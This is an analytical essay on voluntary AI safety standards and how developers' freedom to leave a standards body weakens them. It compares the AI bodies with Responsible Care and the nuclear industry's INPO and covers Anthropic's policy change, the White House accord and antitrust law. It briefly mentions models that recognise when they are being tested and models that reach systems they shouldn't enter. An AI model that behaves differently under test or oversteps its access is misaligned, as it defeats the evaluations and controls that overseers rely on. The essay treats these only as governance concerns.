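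Current and planned AI bodies offer some of this, but none offers all five:

| Body | What it offers challengers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | A panel of independent experts can formally alert it to risks, companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain about the model's developer, and EU law protects whistleblowers | Campaign groups get no access to models and no money |
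| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Consumer, union, environmental and small-business groups get a right to take part and some public money | No vote and no models to test |
| CAISSI | The public can comment on some draft guidance | No access, money or appeal |
| UK AI Security Institute | It publishes its methods and has funded some outside research | No legal right to contest its work |
| SAFA (planned) | Nothing announced | All five |

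Europe comes closest, but it has given different powers to different people. Experts on the AI Office's panel can issue warnings that the office has to consider, and the office can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. The consumer and union groups at JTC 21 have a reason to speak for the public, but they can't examine a model. The EU could combine these powers without creating another body by letting a few public-interest groups nominate cleared testers, paying for the tests with a levy on developers, and requiring the AI Office to respond publicly to the findings.

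## What changes when compliance is voluntary

Most AI safety standards are still voluntary, so a developer can legally refuse to join a standards body, ignore its standards, or leave. The other members know this and won't propose much that would make the developer leave, so it can influence the standards without winning over a commissioner or filling a committee with its engineers. Winning an appeal against a lenient standard also achieves little if the developer that lost can then leave the body.

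### What three laboratories will accept

Suppose three laboratories are negotiating a joint standard for models that might help someone make a pathogen, and the standard would require the same amount of safety work from each. The first laboratory will do up to 10 units of work before it leaves, the second up to 6 and the third up to 3. If the standard-setting body wants to keep all three, it can require at most 3 units from each, for a total of 9. If it lets the third laboratory leave, it can require 6 units from each of the other two, for a total of 12.

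On those figures the body should let the third laboratory go. But a laboratory outside the agreement can release its models sooner and take customers from the members, so the members will put up with less. Suppose each unbound rival lowers the cost a member will bear by 4:

| Who joins | Standard if outsiders don't matter | Total | Standard if each outsider lowers tolerance by 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
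| All three | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| First and second | 6 | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| First alone | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The second laboratory now accepts only 2, so the pair produces 4 units, far fewer than the 9 that all three produce together. If each outsider lowers a member's tolerance by *d*, the pair produces 2 × (6 − *d*) units, which is more than 9 only when *d* is below 1.5. A small body with a high standard therefore makes sense where members lose little business to outsiders. Frontier developers compete hard for the same customers and investors, so a large body with a low standard may be the best available in their case.

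The total may also be the wrong measure. If one careless laboratory can cause an outbreak, the pair's extra work does little to protect the public from the laboratory that left.

A body run by honest people could therefore settle on 3 even if they all thought the public needed 8. This would not be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires somebody to have directed the body away from the public interest, because the body has done as much for the public as it can while its members are free to leave. Critics might still suspect capture, since the standard is lenient and developers like it.

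### What directors and challengers can still do

Independent directors could outvote the developers and adopt a standard of 6, but the third laboratory would then leave. The second would follow once it felt the competition, and the public would be worse off than under a standard of 3, no matter how many seats outsiders held.

Independent directors can still affect how strict the standard is below the limit. Only the third laboratory knows that its true limit is 3, and it may claim that it will leave at anything above 1.5. The others would do better to accept 1.5 than to lose it, because three laboratories at 1.5 do 4.5 units of work and two at 2 do only 4. If it claims a limit below about 1.3, the others would do better to let it leave. The bluff can therefore lower the standard from 3 to about 1.3. Good directors can prevent this, but they need engineers who can estimate what a safeguard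 really costs.

Challengers face the same limit inside the body, but outside it they can make leaving more expensive. If leaving cost a laboratory 2 in lost customers or higher insurance premiums, the third laboratory would accept a standard of 5, and the total would rise from 9 to 15. A campaign group that persuades hospitals and banks to buy only from members may therefore achieve more than one that wins a seat on the board.

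A law that binds all three laboratories removes the limit. The body can then adopt 6 or 8, and developers have a much stronger reason to influence the people who vote on it.

### Expertise, speed and global reach

Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue in *Taking Standards Seriously* that voluntary private standards are the most promising way to govern AI, though they don't claim these are ideal. They want to compare such standards with regulation as it works in practice, including its delays and its own problems with industry influence, and they think private standards are the better option.

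Their first two reasons, expertise and speed, are much like Thomas's for an industry-funded body. New AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 a year in industry, and knowledge about AI is spread across many fields. An engineer who understands medical models may know little about self-driving cars. A standards body can draw on people in all these fields without hiring them.

On speed, they point out that European officials spent more than a year designing the AI Act around single-purpose systems before ChatGPT forced legislators to overhaul the draft. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Within months, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched leading Western models with far less computing, though analysts dispute how much less. Members of a private body usually hear about such developments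 first.

Their third reason is global reach. A national law mostly stops at the border, while a laboratory anywhere can adopt a private standard. Treaties could in theory do better, but governments have argued for years over simpler questions such as data flows. Global reach is a serious advantage if American developers are worried about a rival in China, which an American regulator can't fine, though that rival would still have to choose to join.

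Mueller and Yoo also value competition between standards. Wi-Fi became the usual way to connect devices to a local network because it had better range and speed than Bluetooth, which many people had once expected to fill that role. A government that had chosen a standard early might have chosen Bluetooth.

Wi-Fi is a poor guide to safety standards, though. A laptop maker that ignored Wi-Fi would have sold fewer laptops, but a developer that ignores a strict pathogen test saves money and releases its model earlier. Mueller and Yoo accept that some AI standards, such as those against algorithmic bias, burden companies without an immediate benefit. They rely on several outside pressures to make companies adopt these standards anyway.

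Public anger is one possible safeguard against companies abandoning an inclusive body for a more lenient one. It might work if a company announced its departure, but few people would notice that the new body allowed three attempts per question instead of ten. Another possible safeguard is the variety of companies involved, since chipmakers, cloud providers and developers often want different things, though most of them agree on the speed of releases.

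Mueller and Yoo consider the threat of regulation among the most powerful pressures on companies. Companies may accept a fairly strict private standard if they expect something worse without it, so Mueller and Yoo want governments to keep the threat credible. Their case therefore depends on a state that could regulate AI if it had to. An agency with no engineers can't make that threat very credible, so a government that relies on private standards still has to pay for some of the expertise those standards were supposed to save it from buying.

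Mueller and Yoo also suggest helping outsiders with a voting rule that requires agreement within each type of member. Under the usual definition of consensus, a body can adopt a standard over the objections of civil-society groups that make up 15% of its members, as long as it has seriously tried to resolve the objections. In the example, the suggested rule would let campaigners block a standard of 1.5 and hold out for 3, but they couldn't get 6 because the developers would also have a veto.

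### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has tested a voluntary programme on a large scale. In 1984, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most of the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

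Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required certain practices but didn't set the results companies had to achieve. A company had to reduce its waste, for instance, but chose its own target. It also graded its own progress and sent the result to the association. Nobody from outside had to check it, and the association had not expelled any company for falling short. One of the association's board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

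In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies. They used reports that American factories must send to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

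Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. So were large and well-known companies, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. King and Lenox suggest that membership can make it harder for outsiders to pick out the worst companies, because all the members have signed the same code.

Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The researchers are therefore cautious about saying the programme did harm, and more confident that it didn't make members improve faster. They measured only toxic emissions, so members may have made more progress on accidents or transport.

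Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. The rate of improvement rose after 1990, but mostly among companies outside Responsible Care. This may be because the programme turned the attention of campaigners and regulators towards non-members. If so, it helped in a way its designers didn't intend.

In the three-laboratory example, the association kept all its members by setting a standard near zero. Expulsion wouldn't have been much of a threat anyway. As Nash points out in a chapter on trade associations' codes, a company can get many of the benefits of an association's work, such as its lobbying, without belonging to it.

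The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 spill for the US president, viewed the programme more favourably. It cited an analysis that credits executives of leading companies with pressing those that lagged behind to follow the codes. King and Lenox's data are better evidence for the 1990s, because such pressure matters only if emissions then fall. But the programme also changed. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the study by saying that it had replaced the codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

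### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear companies set up a much stronger body after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to inspect every plant, and had carried out more than 1,200 inspections by 2010. According to *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012), the companies' chief executives meet in private once a year, and INPO's president shows them each company's score, from one to five. Executives whose companies score a one get plaques, and those whose companies score a four or five have to sit through a discussion of their problems. One chief executive called it "management by embarrassment".

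INPO could do more than embarrass a company. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, its inspectors found managers who wouldn't enforce proper standards, and a year later they found serious problems again. INPO's president wrote the owner's chief executive a stern letter and met him privately, but the next inspection's results were still bad. INPO then formed a panel from other nuclear companies, which criticised the owner's senior managers so harshly that the company's board pushed them into early retirement. The new managers carried out INPO's reforms.

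Companies accepted this treatment partly because an accident at one plant could close all of them. The head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives that each company was "a hostage of every other". The companies also had little to gain by cutting corners, since regulators controlled their prices and they rarely competed for customers. In the three-laboratory example, *d* would be close to zero.

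The industry also had a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a plant and by 2012 had about 4,000 employees and a budget of $1 billion. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC could then do its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Insurers add to the pressure because a plant's rating affects its premium, according to slides published by CSIS. In slides on why INPO works, its former chief executive James Ellis also lists insurance rates among the things that hold companies to account.

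INPO did all this without independent directors. Its founders had planned to put people from outside the industry on the board, but dropped the idea because companies might not have accepted such a board's authority. Companies' freedom to leave therefore also shaped the design of INPO itself. INPO's record suggests that outside directors are not essential when the regulator and insurer are separate from the body and an accident at one member harms them all.

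INPO's secrecy is harder to copy. INPO used to send its inspection reports to the whole industry, but the inspectors softened their language because chief executives worried about the consequences. Ellis says discussions became more open when INPO began sending each report only to the plant's owner. An AI standards body might get more honest reports by doing the same. But a challenger that can't see the reports can't tell whether the body is strict, so someone in government would have to see them.

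American nuclear plants did improve, from producing less than half of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010. The risk of an unplanned shutdown fell faster after Three Mile Island than before it, especially at the plants that had been worst. INPO's contribution is difficult to tell because the NRC also changed its own oversight after the accident, better operators took over many plants, and new pricing rules rewarded plants that ran reliably.

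Some critics also thought the NRC had come to rely too much on INPO. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the campaign group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". Taylor and Wolak report similar criticism. Even a good private body can weaken the regulator it depends on if legislators start to think the regulator has little left to do.

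Offshore oil companies used voluntary standards to fend off regulation. For years, their trade association argued against a rule requiring every company to show it had a complete safety management system, and recommended voluntary practices instead. The government announced the compulsory version in September 2010, five months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout and almost two decades after Britain had adopted a similar approach. The commission on the spill looked to INPO as a model for the oil industry, but insisted that industry self-policing could only supplement government oversight.

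### What frontier developers have promised so far

AI developers compete much harder than nuclear companies did, and no agency like the NRC backs up their promises. A disaster caused by one developer could lead to strict rules for all of them, so each depends to some extent on the others to avoid one. But a country that could replace nuclear power with gas may find it harder to give up AI. Taylor and Wolak make this point about banks, which took large risks before 2008 partly because people thought the economy couldn't do without them.

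The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, looks more like Responsible Care in its early years than like INPO. Its shared practices are useful where members save money by learning from each other, for example about how to stop a model from recognising a test. The forum is much less suited to making a member delay a profitable release, because it has no regulator like the NRC and no insurer to turn to when a member refuses.

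A company can also make a promise by itself. Anthropic had pledged to pause development of a model if it didn't have adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

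This is what the three-laboratory example predicts. Anthropic was willing to give up less when unbound rivals were close behind, and since nobody else was a party to its promise, nobody could stop it from changing the terms. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the competition left it little choice or gave it a convenient reason. Its decision in November to put off training a model by at least six weeks suggests that it is still willing to give up something. Legislators can at least learn from the new version that rules binding Anthropic's rivals would remove its stated reason for not pausing.

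The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, brought in more companies at a lower price. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a single page that asks each company for four things:

- internal controls that monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and stop them from gaining access to systems they shouldn't enter;
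- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board, which hears from the team and the auditor.

The accord's signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia reportedly opposed the stricter body that became the plan for SAFA. The accord therefore resembles the choice in the example that has everybody and a low standard, while SAFA resembles the one that has fewer members and possibly a higher standard.

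Like Responsible Care's codes, the accord mostly lists things a company must have without specifying what those things must achieve. A developer could hire an auditor, form a committee and still release a model that scores 65 on the pathogen test. Using an auditor is better than Responsible Care's self-grading, but how much better depends on who chooses the auditor and whether anyone else sees the findings.

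The dates that the White House announced on 3 December also cover the internal team and the controls, as CNA reported:

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

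The dates make it easier for journalists and legislators to notice a company that does nothing. But the auditors may arrive a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and each company will apparently write its own. A company could set a low minimum, meet it and get a clean report. The promise about the board committee is the weakest of the three, although that committee is supposed to supervise the rest.

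The accord would work better with a credible threat behind it. The president described it as companies policing themselves, and its text says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". A White House task force led by the director of national intelligence could eventually supply a threat. The task force has 120 days to answer questions about the government's role and has commissioned a study of risks including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). For now, state laws and the FRONTIER Act probably worry developers more.

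Existing law already gives these promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and Mueller and Yoo suggest using this power against companies that falsely claim to follow a standard. The FTC could, for example, act against a company that says it tests every model with ten attempts per question but uses only three. But this also gives companies a reason to promise little and in vague terms, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to take safety seriously.

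### What competitors may agree to

Even developers that want a stricter standard may be unable to agree on one, because agreements between competitors to limit what they sell can violate antitrust law. A shared method for scoring the pathogen test carries little legal risk, because each developer still decides for itself what to do with the score. An agreement that nobody will release a model scoring above 50 until every developer has better safeguards is riskier, because it keeps products off the market.

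Antitrust law also often limits the penalties an industry can impose on companies that break a collective agreement. King and Lenox give this as one reason why Responsible Care was so lenient. If two laboratories told their suppliers not to deal with the third until it adopted their standard, the third could sue. *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube* show that such suits can succeed when incumbents use a standard against a competitor.

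The same problem rules out a deal that would help everyone in the three-laboratory example. The first laboratory will bear a cost of up to 10, so at a standard of 6 it has 4 to spare. It could pay the third laboratory 3 to accept 6 as well. All three would then follow the higher standard, for a total of 18, without exceeding their limits. But a company that pays a competitor to release products more slowly risks a lawsuit.

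The accord says its signatories will meet regularly to establish standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Suits like those already filed against developers can discourage participation even if they fail. A company's lawyers may tell it to skip any meeting where competitors discuss release dates, and a company that dislikes a strict standard can use the same advice as an excuse.

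Congress could exempt joint delays that a public agency has confirmed. A slowdown under Hassabis's plan would also need this safeguard. But if Congress could pass such a law, it could also pass one requiring the safeguards directly, and then developers wouldn't need to agree on anything.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A standard that begins as optional often doesn't stay that way, and it can become compulsory by several routes:

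- **Procurement.** A government department can refuse to buy from developers that don't follow the standard. A developer may still ignore it, but only by giving up a large customer.
- **Insurance.** An insurer can charge more for a company with a poor rating, as nuclear insurers do with INPO's.
- **Courts.** When someone sues a developer for carelessness, a judge or jury can ask whether it followed the usual standard. Mueller and Yoo write that compliance can count as evidence of reasonable care, though it doesn't settle the question.
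- **Statute or regulation.** A legislature or agency can adopt the text as law. Most American states did this with the boiler code in *Hydrolevel*. Taylor and Wolak note that, according to a number of commentators, the NRC often adopts INPO's standards as its own.

A developer that is free to leave a standard-setting body has little need to capture it, unless it expects to lose that freedom. Suppose lenient wording saves a developer only 1 unit a year while the standard is voluntary, because the developer could ignore a strict one, but would save 20 units a year if the standard became law. If there is a 40% chance that Congress adopts the standard after two years and keeps it for ten, the wording is worth 2 units for the voluntary years and an expected 80 for the possible law, so almost all of the developer's reason to influence the text comes from the chance that it becomes law.

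Developers can also influence a standard more easily at the early stage, because few journalists cover committees that draft optional standards, and public-interest groups with small budgets will probably spend them on bills already before a legislature. By the time the standard matters to these groups, its definitions may be ten years old and other rules may depend on them.

The prospect of a law can also weaken the voluntary standard. A laboratory that would bear a cost of 3 for a year or two may refuse to sign a standard that costs more than 2 if it thinks signing will help make that level permanent. Mueller and Yoo expect the threat of regulation to strengthen voluntary standards, and it can if companies fear that legislators will otherwise write something stricter. But it is likely to weaken them if companies expect legislators to copy the industry's standard. Legislators should therefore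 avoid promising in advance to adopt a private standard.

When lawmakers adopt a private body's standard, the law should name a particular edition, because a reference to the standard "as amended" lets that body change the law later. A public agency with its own engineers should test the standard before it takes effect. Courts should treat compliance only as evidence, as California's SB 813 does with audits.

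Legislators should also ask which proposals the body dropped because a member threatened to leave. In the example, the laboratories settled on 3 only because the third laboratory could leave. If a law binds all three, copying the 3 into it would preserve a compromise that is no longer needed. A voluntary body could help by recording each threat in its minutes, along with the standard it would otherwise have chosen.
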